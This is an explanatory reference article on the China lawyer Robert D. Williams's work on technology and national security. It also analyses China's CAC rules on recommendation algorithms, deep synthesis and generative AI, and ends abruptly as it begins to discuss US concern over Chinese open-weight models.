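# Robert D. Williams on Chinese technology law, and China's rules for algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI

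## Who Williams is and what he has published

Robert D. Williams is a lawyer and China specialist who became executive director of the Paul Tsai China Center at Yale Law School in 2015. He has written on Chinese law, technology and national security for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and for Lawfare, a website on national security law. Three Chinese rules in a related field took effect in 2022 and 2023. They cover recommendation algorithms (software that selects or ranks what a user sees, such as a video feed), deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video, including deepfakes) and generative AI services open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of all three. No known text by Williams discusses any of them. His closest works in subject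 are two long papers from 2020, one on Chinese technology companies in the United States and one on China and international law, and a policy brief from November 2020 that reuses part of the first paper. His latest known article dates from 28 December 2021, before the first rule took effect, though later articles, interviews or testimony may exist.

### Career

Before law school Williams taught at Shandong University in Weihai, on China's east coast. He also worked for the China program of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, according to *Robert Williams*, a biography that the course directory Coursalytics copied from Brookings. At Harvard Law School he co-founded the *Harvard National Security Journal* and was its editor-in-chief.

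Brookings' curriculum vitae of Robert D. Williams (2018) gives the dates of his legal career. In 2010 he clerked at the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that advises the executive branch on what the law allows. He then clerked for a federal appeals judge and spent a year at the law firm Butler Snow. He joined Yale's China center as a fellow in 2012, became a senior fellow and lecturer in law in 2013, and became executive director in 2015. In 2018 he also became a nonresident fellow at Brookings and a contributing editor of Lawfare. According to Brookings' biography of Paul Gewirtz, a constitutional lawyer, he founded the Yale center in 1999 as The China Law Center. The center combines research and teaching with cooperative projects.

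Much of Williams's work there had nothing to do with technology. He worked with Chinese counterparts on the professionalism and openness of courts, food and drug safety, the lawyers who advise government bodies, and alternatives to prison. He also worked on administrative litigation, in which citizens sue government agencies over their decisions. In an early article for the online magazine ChinaFile, in December 2013, he wrote about China's promise to abolish re-education through labor, a system that let police send people to camps without a trial.

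The other strand was Track II dialogue, or unofficial talks between experts from two countries. Scholars and former officials can raise ideas there that a serving diplomat could not raise without seeming to commit a government. In the "Track 1.5" variant, serving officials join the experts. Williams's dialogues covered cybersecurity and technology governance, the South China Sea and regional security, and trade and investment. Graham Webster, then his colleague, was responsible for the center's US–China Track II dialogues for five years, according to Webster's Lawfare biography. Participants usually agree not to attribute remarks, so if Williams ever discussed Chinese AI regulation in these dialogues, there is probably no citable record of it.

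It is unclear which posts Williams still holds. Lawfare's undated biography of him lists both the Yale and the Brookings positions. His Brookings fellowship has very likely ended, because by January 2026 the Brookings China center's expert list did not include him, though it still included his Yale colleagues Gewirtz, Jamie Horsley and Susan Thornton. He is also not among the lecturers listed in Yale Law School's *Administration and Faculty* for 2026–27, but that list seems to omit staff who only do research, so he could still be running the Yale center.

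### Writings

Williams cites most of his earlier articles in the notes to two of his 2020 papers, *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* and *Crafting a Multilateral Technology and Cybersecurity Policy*, and those notes supply most of the dates and co-authors below. After the ChinaFile article his main pieces are:

- November 2017: *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail "Norm" Against Commercial Espionage* (Lawfare, with the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith), on the weakness of a US–China promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking.
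- February 2018: *The 'China, Inc.+' Challenge to Cyberspace Norms* (Hoover Institution), on the blurred line between state and company in China.
- July 2018: *The Innovation-Security Conundrum in U.S.-China Relations* (Lawfare), on how to protect technology without stifling it.
- October 2018: *Is China Interfering in American Politics?* (Lawfare, with Rush Doshi), on Chinese political influence in the United States.
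- October 2018: *A Deepening U.S.-China Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Lawfare, with Ben Buchanan), on the risk of escalation in cyberspace and the interests the two countries share there.
- November 2018: *In the Balance* (Lawfare), on US export controls for AI and other new technologies.
- December 2018: *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Lawfare, with Goldsmith), on criminal charges against hackers who will never reach an American court.
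- February 2019: *Keeping Huawei Hardware Out of the U.S. Is Not Enough to Secure 5G* (with Tom Wheeler, for Lawfare), on the security of mobile networks.
- July 2019: *Securing 5G Networks* (Council on Foreign Relations), on the same problem, with recommendations.
- November 2019: *Reflections on TikTok and Data Privacy as National Security* (Lawfare), on why American officials came to treat personal data as a security matter.
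- February 2020: *America's Hopelessly Anemic Response to One of the Largest Personal-Data Breaches Ever* (for *The Atlantic*), on the theft of data on 147 million Americans from the credit-reporting agency Equifax.
- October 2020: *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* (University of Pennsylvania), the long paper on Chinese technology companies.
- 2020: the long paper on China and international law.
- November 2020: *Crafting a Multilateral Technology and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brookings), a brief urging the next US administration to work with allies.
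- Winter 2020–21: *To enhance data security, federal privacy legislation is just a start* (Brookings), on the limits of a US privacy law.
- December 2021: *Can Europe Avert a US-China War?* (Project Syndicate, with Moritz Rudolf), on a European-led effort to calm tensions, modeled on the Helsinki Process of the 1970s.

He also joined an August 2020 episode of *The Lawfare Podcast* on the state of US–China relations.

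Nearly all of this is advice to Washington. The Hoover essay comes closest of the short pieces to discussing Chinese law itself, and Williams condensed its argument for Lawfare in *Cyberspace Norms and U.S.-China Relations* (2018). He starts from a September 2015 agreement in which Xi Jinping and Barack Obama renounced state-backed theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Applying that promise requires distinguishing the state from companies, and commercial aims from security aims, and Williams argues that neither distinction works well in China. Private firms as well as state-owned ones often have close ties to officials and help carry out state policy, and the Communist Party is present throughout the economy. The National Security Law of 2015 defines national security to include economic welfare and cultural and social concerns, which is so broad that almost any goal the party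 adopts can count as a security goal.

Williams takes the label "China, Inc." from Mark Wu and others, who use it for the state's role in the Chinese economy. He adds a plus sign to stand for China's broad concept of security. In practice, he writes, even if investigators could trace every intrusion to the person at the keyboard, they might be unable to tell whether the state controlled that person, or whether the theft served a purpose the 2015 agreement forbids. One of his examples is the cyber "militias" reported to exist in Chinese businesses and universities, whose links to the government and the army are ambiguous. He grants that such problems are not necessarily unique to China. His evidence for the broad security concept comes from the statute and from speeches, which anyone can check, but his account of militias and intrusions depends on outside reporting about activity that those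 involved have strong reasons to hide.

Williams's writing on how a government should regulate AI is mainly about the United States. Brookings republished *In the Balance* as *Protecting sensitive technologies without constricting their development*. It discusses an August 2018 law that required the US Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and control their export. That November, the department listed 14 broad categories, including AI, and gave the public 30 days to comment. Williams thought a blanket control on AI would backfire. When the US government began regulating aerospace after the Second World War, it was the industry's largest customer and paid for most of its research. Neither is true of AI. AI companies depend on commercial markets and large data sets, and a costly licensing process for sales to China could lead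 them to cut or move their research. Williams supported controls on technologies that give the United States a specific military or intelligence advantage, provided that allies joined in.

In the privacy article of 2020–21, Williams applied the same preference for narrow, general rules to data protection. He wanted a federal law covering every company that handles Americans' data, wherever it has its headquarters, partly because one-off measures against TikTok and WeChat made Washington look as if it were copying Beijing's treatment of American platforms. He did not expect such a law to resolve the dispute over data transfers from Europe. The EU's top court had just struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, mainly because of American surveillance law, which a consumer privacy statute would not change.

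### Colleagues who discussed the rules

Several people at the same Yale center did discuss the Chinese rules, and readers could easily mistake their work for his. Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow there, founded China Law Translate, which The Wire China describes as a website hosting open-source translations and analysis of Chinese laws. Samm Sacks, who works on Chinese data policy, is another. Lawfare's biography of Jamie P. Horsley lists affiliations with both the Yale center and Brookings, the same two institutions as Williams.

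None of this means Williams shares their readings. They publish under their own names, and Brookings articles, including Williams's, carry a notice that each publication represents the sole views of its authors. Williams cites Sacks in his 2020 papers, but only on the furor over TikTok and the idea that China has a large data advantage in AI. Both citations predate all three rules.

### The CAC and the rank of its rules

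The CAC took on its present role in 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, put it in charge of online content. It is both a state agency and the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. Its remit has grown to include data protection and cybersecurity. That history fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2023) finding that information control is a central goal of all three rules, though they also protect workers and consumers. Each rule requires certain providers to register details of their algorithms with the CAC, a process called algorithm filing.

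All three are departmental rules, which in China rank below both laws and administrative regulations. Laws rank below the constitution, and only the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee can pass them. The National Security Law that Williams discusses is one. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and bodies of similar standing issue departmental rules within their own fields.

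Departmental rules bind companies, but the departments that issue them have less freedom than a legislature. Under the Legislation Law, which governs how China makes its laws, these departments must be carrying out a law or a decision of the State Council, and without such a basis they may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties. They can create only light penalties, chiefly warnings and limited fines, so heavier ones must come from a higher-ranking text. In administrative lawsuits, one of Williams's subjects at Yale, judges must follow laws and State Council regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules, and can decline to apply a rule that conflicts with a higher-ranking text.

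In exchange, the regulator can act faster because it can issue a rule without waiting for the legislature. The August 2026 version of Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide, still describes separate measures for separate technologies, now including labeling of AI-generated content and human-like AI services, rather than a single comprehensive instrument. China has no general AI law, so the three CAC rules serve as the substantive regulation of AI products there, according to the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

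## What the three Chinese rules require and what they rest on

A Chinese app can fall under all three rules because each covers a type of service rather than a type of company. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms created the algorithm filing requirement, and the 2023 rules on deep synthesis and generative AI both reuse it.

### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC published a draft of this rule on 27 August 2021. It issued the final text on 31 December jointly with the industry ministry, the public security ministry (which runs the police) and the national market regulator. The rule took effect on 1 March 2022.

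China's rule on algorithms grew out of a dispute over a news app. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, dates the dispute to December 2016, when the founder of ByteDance told a business magazine that his app Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its readers. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all the more. In April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan writes that the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao had given that decision to software.

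Article 6 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations". Article 11 requires them to intervene manually where needed so that front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows carry suitable material. The provisions apply to much more than news. Article 2 covers algorithms that generate content, personalize recommendations, rank items, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions. "Dispatch" includes the systems that assign orders to delivery riders and drivers.

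Article 17 requires providers to offer users either an option that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns recommendations off. Users can also delete the tags the system has attached to them, and the provider must give them an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. Article 21 forbids unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits.

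Article 20 requires companies that dispatch gig work to protect workers' pay, rest and vacation, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay and hours. It sets no maximum shift or minimum delivery time. Sheehan traces the clause to a 2020 magazine article on delivery riders, which drew on work by Chinese labor sociologists and caused a public outcry.

Algorithm filing applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they could sway opinion or move people to act together. The provider has 10 working days after launch to submit its name, the algorithm's type and use, and a self-assessment (Article 24). If the papers are complete, the CAC must grant the filing within 30 working days and publish it (Article 25). On paper, this is registration after launch rather than licensing. In August 2022 the CAC published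 summaries of 30 algorithms. The public sees only a limited version of each filing. Sheehan (2023) reports in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the full version includes the data sets used in training, and that some companies had to make more than five filings for one app.

The penalties are light and uneven. Under Article 31, a company that breaches the filing, transparency or off-switch requirements gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the breach is serious, it faces a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). Under Article 32, breaches of the values, pricing and gig-worker clauses are handled under whatever other laws and rules apply, so a rider with a complaint over Article 20 depends mainly on labor law.

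### Deep synthesis

The CAC issued the deep synthesis rule with the industry and public security ministries on 25 November 2022, ten months after publishing a draft, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. Regulators were originally worried about deepfakes. In February 2019 a user calling himself "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television series, and the video went viral. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, later popularized "deep synthesis" as a blander name for the technology, and regulators adopted the term.

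Most of the duties fall on whoever offers the service to users. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a database copy of a translation by Jeremy Daum's website China Law Translate, sets out the main ones:

- Verify users' real identities, for instance by phone or identity card number, before letting them publish (Article 9).
- Review what users put in and what the system produces (Article 10).
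- Prompt anyone editing a face or voice to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's consent (Article 14).
- Attach a mark to all output that does not interfere with its use, and keep logs (Article 16).
- Add a conspicuous label where output might mislead the public, as with face swaps, cloned voices and chatbots that imitate people (Article 17).

In The China Project's podcast *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023), Daum explained that the visible label warns the audience, while the technical label lets the authorities trace which tool made the content. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove either label. Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, doubted that this could work for text, since a user who copies a chatbot's answer leaves the label behind. Daum wondered whether someone who reposts such text without knowing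 it had a label would be liable.

The rule also covers companies the public never deals with. A "technical supporter", such as a firm that supplies a face-swap model to someone else's app, shares the duties on training data and on periodic review of the algorithm. It must assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices, or that might involve national security or the nation's image (Article 15). It must also make an algorithm filing under Article 19. AGORA's text of that article omits the procedure, but the translation held by CYRILLA specifies the one in the recommendation algorithm rule. App stores must check that the services they carry have completed their filings and assessments (Article 13).

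Article 22 refers to existing laws for penalties rather than setting its own fine, and provides for heavier penalties where the consequences are serious. Under Article 21, regulators can also require a risky service to suspend updates or new registrations.

### Generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC finalized the deep synthesis rule. That rule already covered text and question-and-answer dialogue, so chatbots had a regulator from the start. But it contained little on training data and applied only to services provided over the internet. The CAC published a draft of a new rule on 11 April 2023 and issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, on 10 July, effective 15 August. Six other bodies signed it: the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the ministries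 of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

The generative AI measures changed more between draft and final text than most Chinese technology rules. The comparison below uses DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) for the draft and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) for the final text.

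| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public in mainland China; research and in-house use exempt (Art. 2) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to increase them (Art. 7) |
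| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Core socialist values | Content must reflect them (Art. 4) | Providers and users must uphold them (Art. 4) |
| Users' identity | Provider must require real identities (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Stop it, correct the model and report it; no deadline (Art. 14) |
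| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None of its own; warnings and suspension (Art. 21) |

The draft's standard for training data was the requirement companies were least likely to meet. Developers train large language models on text from millions of web pages, much of it wrong. Daum gave the example of a picture of an old artwork showing a unicorn, which is false because unicorns do not exist but accurate as a reproduction of the work. He also thought the copyright clause was circular, because it banned data that infringed copyright when the open question was whether training on a work infringes copyright at all. The final text keeps that circularity and drops only the requirement that providers guarantee the quality of their data.

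Commentators overstated some of the other changes. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023), a legal note, correctly reports that the final text removed the language making providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources, but Article 7 still requires providers to use data and models "that have lawful sources". The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats the words "to the public" as an addition, though they were already in the draft. The final text did add a sentence exempting companies, universities and others that do not offer the technology to the public. That sentence settled a puzzle raised by Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum on the draft. Article 2 of the draft mentioned research, but nearly every later article dealt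 only with providers.

Dropping the identity clause probably changed little either, because a public chatbot still counts as deep synthesis, and Article 9 of the deep synthesis rule requires identity checks.

The final text barely softened the political clause, which still bans content ranging from subversion and separatism to false information. It dropped a catch-all for material that might upset economic or social order, but it added harm to the nation's image and extended the clause to users as well as providers. Providers also remain responsible as producers of online content (Article 9), even when they only sell access to a model through a programming interface (Article 22). A service able to sway public opinion needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing (Article 17). If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it (Article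 20), which in practice would mean blocking it.

### The laws underneath

All three rules cite the same three laws in their first article. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, covers network security and the duty to check users' identities. The Data Security Law of 2021 governs how organizations classify and protect data. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, is China's general privacy statute. The two earlier rules also cite the State Council's regulation on internet information services.

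The citations supply the legal basis that a departmental rule needs. For example, the option to turn off recommendations in Article 17 of the recommendation algorithm rule closely follows Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which already required an alternative to personalized marketing. The laws also carry heavier penalties than the rules. A company that gravely breaches the privacy law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, hundreds of times the highest fine in any of the CAC's three rules.

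The Interim Measures added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which promotes research, to their legal basis. The China Project's article cites this and the signatures of the planning agency and the science ministry as signs that Beijing wanted to leave room for innovation. New articles on shared computing power and public training data also support this reading, although they mostly "encourage" and "promote" without setting a budget or a date. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, concluded that the CAC had a less prominent role in the final version. This is less certain, because the CAC had also drafted the two earlier rules alone before bringing in other ministries to sign. Sheehan explains that this was a way to win their support and strengthen enforcement. The longer list of signatories in 2023 could be the same practice on a larger scale.

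### One app under three rules

Suppose a company in Shanghai launches a video app with a personalized feed, a tool that swaps faces in clips, and a chatbot.

The feed comes under the recommendation algorithm rule. Since a popular feed can sway opinion, the company must file the algorithm within 10 working days of launch, do a security assessment and display its filing number in the app (Articles 24, 26 and 27). It must also build the off switch and a page where users can delete their tags (Article 17). Staff must monitor the trending list (Article 11), and the feed must not lead children into addictive use (Article 18).

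The deep synthesis rule applies to the face-swap tool. The company must verify a user's identity before the user can post a clip. When the user uploads a photograph of a colleague, the app must prompt the user to notify the colleague and get consent. The finished clip must carry a hidden mark and a visible label. If the company licensed the model from another firm, that firm must do its own assessment and filing.

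All three rules apply to the chatbot. The Interim Measures set requirements for its training data, make its provider responsible for what it produces and ban subversive content. The labeling requirements are in the deep synthesis rule, to which Article 12 of the Interim Measures refers. The provider files through the procedure in the recommendation algorithm rule. The Interim Measures did not apply while only employees were testing the chatbot.

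If the user strips the label from the face-swapped clip and reposts it, the user breaks Article 18 of the deep synthesis rule. If the company then notices the unlabeled clip in its feed, Article 9 of the recommendation algorithm rule requires the company to label it before it can spread further.

### Competing readings of the CAC's approach

Sheehan says the overriding goal of the rules is to make the technology serve the party's agenda, above all by controlling information. Dealing with AI's social and economic effects comes second, and helping China lead in AI comes third. The Asia Society likewise calls control of information the government's top priority, and the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes it as a core design requirement. In April 2023, ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Regulations* predicted that censorship would conflict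 directly with China's ambitions in AI.

The drafting history supports the ranking. Concern about the news app Toutiao came before concern about delivery riders, and in 2023 the CAC gave way on accuracy, deadlines and fines while keeping nearly all of the political clause. But censorship doesn't require rules on riders' rest or on prices that vary by customer, and those clauses are too specific to be just for show. Sheehan himself says that academics, journalists and an angry public got them added after the process had begun. The aim of controlling information therefore explains why the rules were written, but much less of their content.

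Daum, a colleague of Williams at Yale, sees mainly continuity. He recalled Bill Clinton's remark that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall, and said Clinton had been right, because the Jell-O keeps slipping and Chinese regulators keep adding nails. Regulators wrote rules for livestreaming, comment sections, recommendation algorithms and chatbots, each carrying over the same concerns. He said these concerns include censorship, but also discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation and privacy, which most governments share. He expected the authorities to act mainly against content that causes a disturbance, with a chilling effect on harmless speech. He based that forecast on older speech rules, before anyone had enforced the Interim Measures.

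Samm Sacks, also at Yale, stressed the conflict inside the government. On a July 2023 panel, recorded in Brookings' *The geopolitics of generative AI* (2023), she borrowed Schaefer's phrase that every Chinese technology law has a little sweet and a little sour in it. She counted the values clause as sour, and consent, non-discrimination and labeling as sweet. She had been told that the CAC, left to itself, would "lock it all down", and she thought the science ministry might act as a counterweight by drafting a general AI law. China still has no such law, so the ministry has had less means of checking the CAC than she expected.

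In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the Interim Measures and local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection, and that they inform and coordinate the industry, helping it grow, more than they restrict it. The changes from draft to final text fit her argument well. The recommendation algorithm rule fits it less well, because it gives users an off switch and a right to an explanation.

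Sheehan also makes an argument about method, which holds whichever motive came first. China writes what he calls vertical rules, each for a particular group of applications, while the European Union's AI Act tries to cover nearly all applications in one law. China also revises quickly, issuing a new rule when an old one falls short. This approach lets regulators move fast. The CAC could draft the generative AI rule within months of ChatGPT's release because the filing system already existed. But the approach also leads to duplication, since the deep synthesis rule and the Interim Measures cover almost the same applications and companies have to comply with both. Officials were also learning as they went. At early meetings about the filings, company representatives had to use metaphors to explain their own algorithms.

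### The rules in late 2026

All three rules remain in force. The legal database China Justice Observer still lists the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) as valid, and later measures have added to the three rules without replacing any of them.

The most direct addition is a set of labelling rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which four bodies issued on 7 March 2025 and which took effect that September. The Methods cite the Cybersecurity Law and the earlier CAC rules as their basis. They set detailed duties for Daum's two kinds of label, visible notices for the audience and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and give platforms a role in checking for both.

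The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law itself in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Under a new article, the state will support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical standards and monitor risks more closely. The amendment also raised fines. The CAC's rules leave many penalties to that law, so breaking them can now bring higher fines even though their text hasn't changed.

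China has no general AI law yet, only drafts by scholars. The State Council said in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, and Sheehan expected a law that would build on the existing rules. By mid-2026, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, three academic groups had written their own drafts. These differ on how to divide liability between the developer of a model and the companies that build on it, a question the three rules leave largely open. One draft would make the developer fully liable, alongside those companies, if it knew or should have known of the misuse. Another would divide liability according to each party's fault, control and contribution to the harm. Scholars' drafts sometimes influence legislation. A professor who led an expert draft of the privacy law in 2019 took part in the whole legislative process, and the 2021 law resembles his text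 in places.

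## Williams on Chinese technology companies and national security

*Beyond Huawei and TikTok* appeared in October 2020, two months after Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok. Washington had already restricted federal agencies' use of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and stopped carriers from buying it with federal subsidies. Williams argues that officials' worries about the two companies are "scarcely amenable to characterization in terms of discrete national security risks". Fears of spying had become mixed with commercial rivalry and moral objections, and he tries to separate them. He says he wants to highlight the issues rather than resolve them, so the paper is more useful for sorting the arguments than for judging either company.

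### Securitization

Williams describes his subject as one aspect of the "securitization" of technology policy. He puts the word in quotation marks and never defines it, but he uses it to mean treating a commercial or technical question as a matter of national security. This is looser than the usual meaning in international relations theory, which is presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

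His main example is personal data. He writes that American officials have come to equate data security with national security, perhaps without noticing. In a footnote he calls this a striking shift that arguably brings the United States closer to views the Chinese government has long held.

He doesn't use the word to accuse anyone of inventing a threat. Chinese hackers took security-clearance records and other sensitive information on 22 million Americans from the government's personnel office, and data on nearly 80 million customers from the health insurer Anthem. A foreign intelligence service could combine such records to find officials it might blackmail.

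### The concerns he separates

Some of the risks come from the technology itself, regardless of who makes the product. 5G mobile networks and AI have both civilian and military uses, and many other technologies depend on them, which Williams calls the "omni-use problem." In older phone networks, traffic passed through central hardware where operators could check it. 5G handles traffic with software spread throughout the network, which leaves fewer places to inspect. The AI image recognition behind a social network can also pick out military targets in drone footage. Attackers can corrupt an AI system's training data so that the system makes mistakes.

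Other risks come from China's political system, where Williams finds four sources of distrust:

- **Strategic intentions.** Plans such as Made in China 2025 set market-share targets for Chinese companies, and foreign governments read them as plans to push out foreign ones.
- **Economic policy.** Williams treats the theft of trade secrets as a direct threat. He thinks subsidies and forced technology transfer probably breach the spirit of world trade rules, and he regards hiring foreign experts or investing in start-ups as more benign competition.
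- **Party-state power over companies.** Beijing might order a company to hand over data or help with spying.
- **Human rights and values.** A company might assist repression in China, export surveillance tools, or apply Chinese censorship to American users.

Separating these concerns matters because they call for different remedies. A complaint about subsidies calls for trade measures and isn't evidence that a phone mast is being used for spying. Williams doesn't fully separate the categories, however. He calls technical standards mainly an economic issue, but adds that patent royalties from them could become a security advantage by helping a distrusted company expand abroad.

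### What he says about Chinese law

Williams spends only about three of the paper's 44 pages on the party-state's power over companies. He argues that China's legal and political system makes it impossible for even a company that wants independence to prove credibly that it is independent. He finds it "inconceivable" that a Chinese company could meaningfully resist a request for data, or for help with "intelligence work", on a national security matter. The phrase "intelligence work" echoes China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, but he neither names the law nor analyzes its wording. For the legal point, he cites a paper on Huawei's obligations by Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law.

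Williams says more about practice than about legal text, but not much about either. Reforms have made Chinese judges more professional, he writes, but China still lacks an independent judiciary, especially in politically "sensitive cases". A company with a good legal argument therefore has no reliable place to make it. He can't imagine a Chinese company refusing its government the way Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone.

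Williams also thinks American politicians have overstated the party's control. He quotes the political scientist Meg Rithmire, who argues that much of the state's larger role in the economy is a reaction to perceived threats rather than a central plan. He also draws on Samm Sacks's point that Beijing lacks unfettered real-time access to every company's data, although it can get what it wants. He mentions in a footnote that some companies have resisted requests unrelated to national security. He cites no documented demand by Beijing for foreign users' data, so his case rests on how the system works.

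### Huawei and ByteDance

Nearly all the concerns count against Huawei. Power grids, vehicles and military communications will depend on 5G, so sabotage could do great harm, and American officials believe Huawei would have to help if Beijing asked. British inspectors reported in 2019 that Huawei's approach to software significantly increased the risk to phone operators, though Williams adds that few if any of its competitors had faced the same scrutiny. US prosecutors had charged the company with stealing trade secrets, and a *Wall Street Journal* investigation put its access to state support at up to $75 billion. Analysts had also documented its work with police in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs and other minorities in large numbers.

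The case against ByteDance depends more on inference. Williams calls worries about Beijing's access to Americans' data "altogether legitimate", but he cites experts who doubt that TikTok's data has much intelligence value, and others who note that many non-Chinese apps collect similar information. The US Commerce Department accused TikTok, without giving details, of taking part in China's program to link civilian and military technology.

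Williams treats reports of censorship on TikTok as possible evidence of Beijing's control over the app, because an app that censors for Beijing "might also be handing over data to Beijing". Such censorship is suggestive at best, since a company might remove a video to avoid trouble in China without sending user data there. He also warns that banning an app to keep out propaganda would raise a First Amendment free speech problem.

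### What he recommends

Williams thought Washington had concentrated on a few Chinese companies and neglected rules for everyone. Besides a federal privacy law, he proposed:

- a digital trade agreement among countries with strong data protection;
- liability for companies that sell finished hardware or software with known, unpatched flaws, an idea he took from a congressional commission on cybersecurity;
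- joint sanctions with allies against organizations that carry out or profit from commercial hacking, where governments can publicly identify the culprit;
- a group of federal agencies to weigh the costs of export controls, blacklists, immigration rules and subsidies together.

Williams would keep the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, for specific risks that general laws miss. He hoped that high standards would eventually give Beijing a reason to moderate the practices that cause distrust, though he admitted this was perhaps unlikely.

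### Whether exposure to state power is reason enough

Critics could use Williams's own account to argue against these proposals. If no Chinese company can refuse Beijing, then a company subject to an American privacy law would face conflicting orders from two governments, and it would probably obey the one that can jail its executives. It would do so in secret, so American regulators might never find out. Excluding the company is the only remedy that doesn't depend on its good faith. Williams sees this difficulty and asks whether a general concern about Chinese access to data is enough to keep a company out of the American market, but he doesn't answer the question.

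Williams does make points that could serve as a reply. He treats security as a question of how much risk to tolerate, so the likely harm matters as well as the exposure. Sabotage of a phone network would do far more damage than a leak of viewing habits. Hackers stole Americans' data from Equifax, Marriott and Anthem, none of which had Chinese owners, so excluding Chinese companies would not stop hackers from getting data the way they usually do. Bans also harm free expression and reduce American influence over China.

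These points show that exclusion has significant drawbacks and would not be sufficient, but it may still be necessary. Williams sets no threshold at which exposure becomes unacceptable, and he doubts that a single rule could settle every case.

In January 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American market. The justices found that the risk of Chinese access to users' data was enough to justify the law. But they were deciding whether it violated the First Amendment, while Williams was mainly concerned with what makes good policy.

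### Algorithm filing and his account of company and state

Williams wrote before China required algorithm filing, so the comparison here is this reference's own.

China's algorithm rules, including their filing requirements, strengthen Williams's account of state influence. In 2020, his evidence that ByteDance had adjusted content to suit the party came from press reports about moderation guidelines and from an anonymous former moderator. Since 2022, a published Chinese rule has required providers to uphold "mainstream" values. Filings also give regulators descriptions of companies' algorithms and training data, and officials who know what a company has are better placed to ask for it.

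The filing requirement also supports Williams's warning against exaggerating the state's reach, because a government with a live view into every company's systems would not need companies to describe them or explain them in metaphors. The requirement applies to services in mainland China, where ByteDance offers TikTok's sister app Douyin but not TikTok.

Williams's central claim is that the government can make secret requests in national security cases and that no court could block them. Filing an algorithm neither creates nor limits that power. His paper has a better example of state control over an algorithm. While ByteDance was negotiating over TikTok in 2020, Beijing introduced export restrictions that could stop it from transferring the app's algorithms and source code. This gave the government a possible veto over the deal, which is much more than a right to information.

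### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

By 2026 the dispute had spread from Chinese companies selling in America to American companies running Chinese AI. Anyone can download, adapt and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numerical values it learned in training. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China released a report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove.

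Williams's distinctions, applied here again by this reference, separate several arguments that the chairmen run together.

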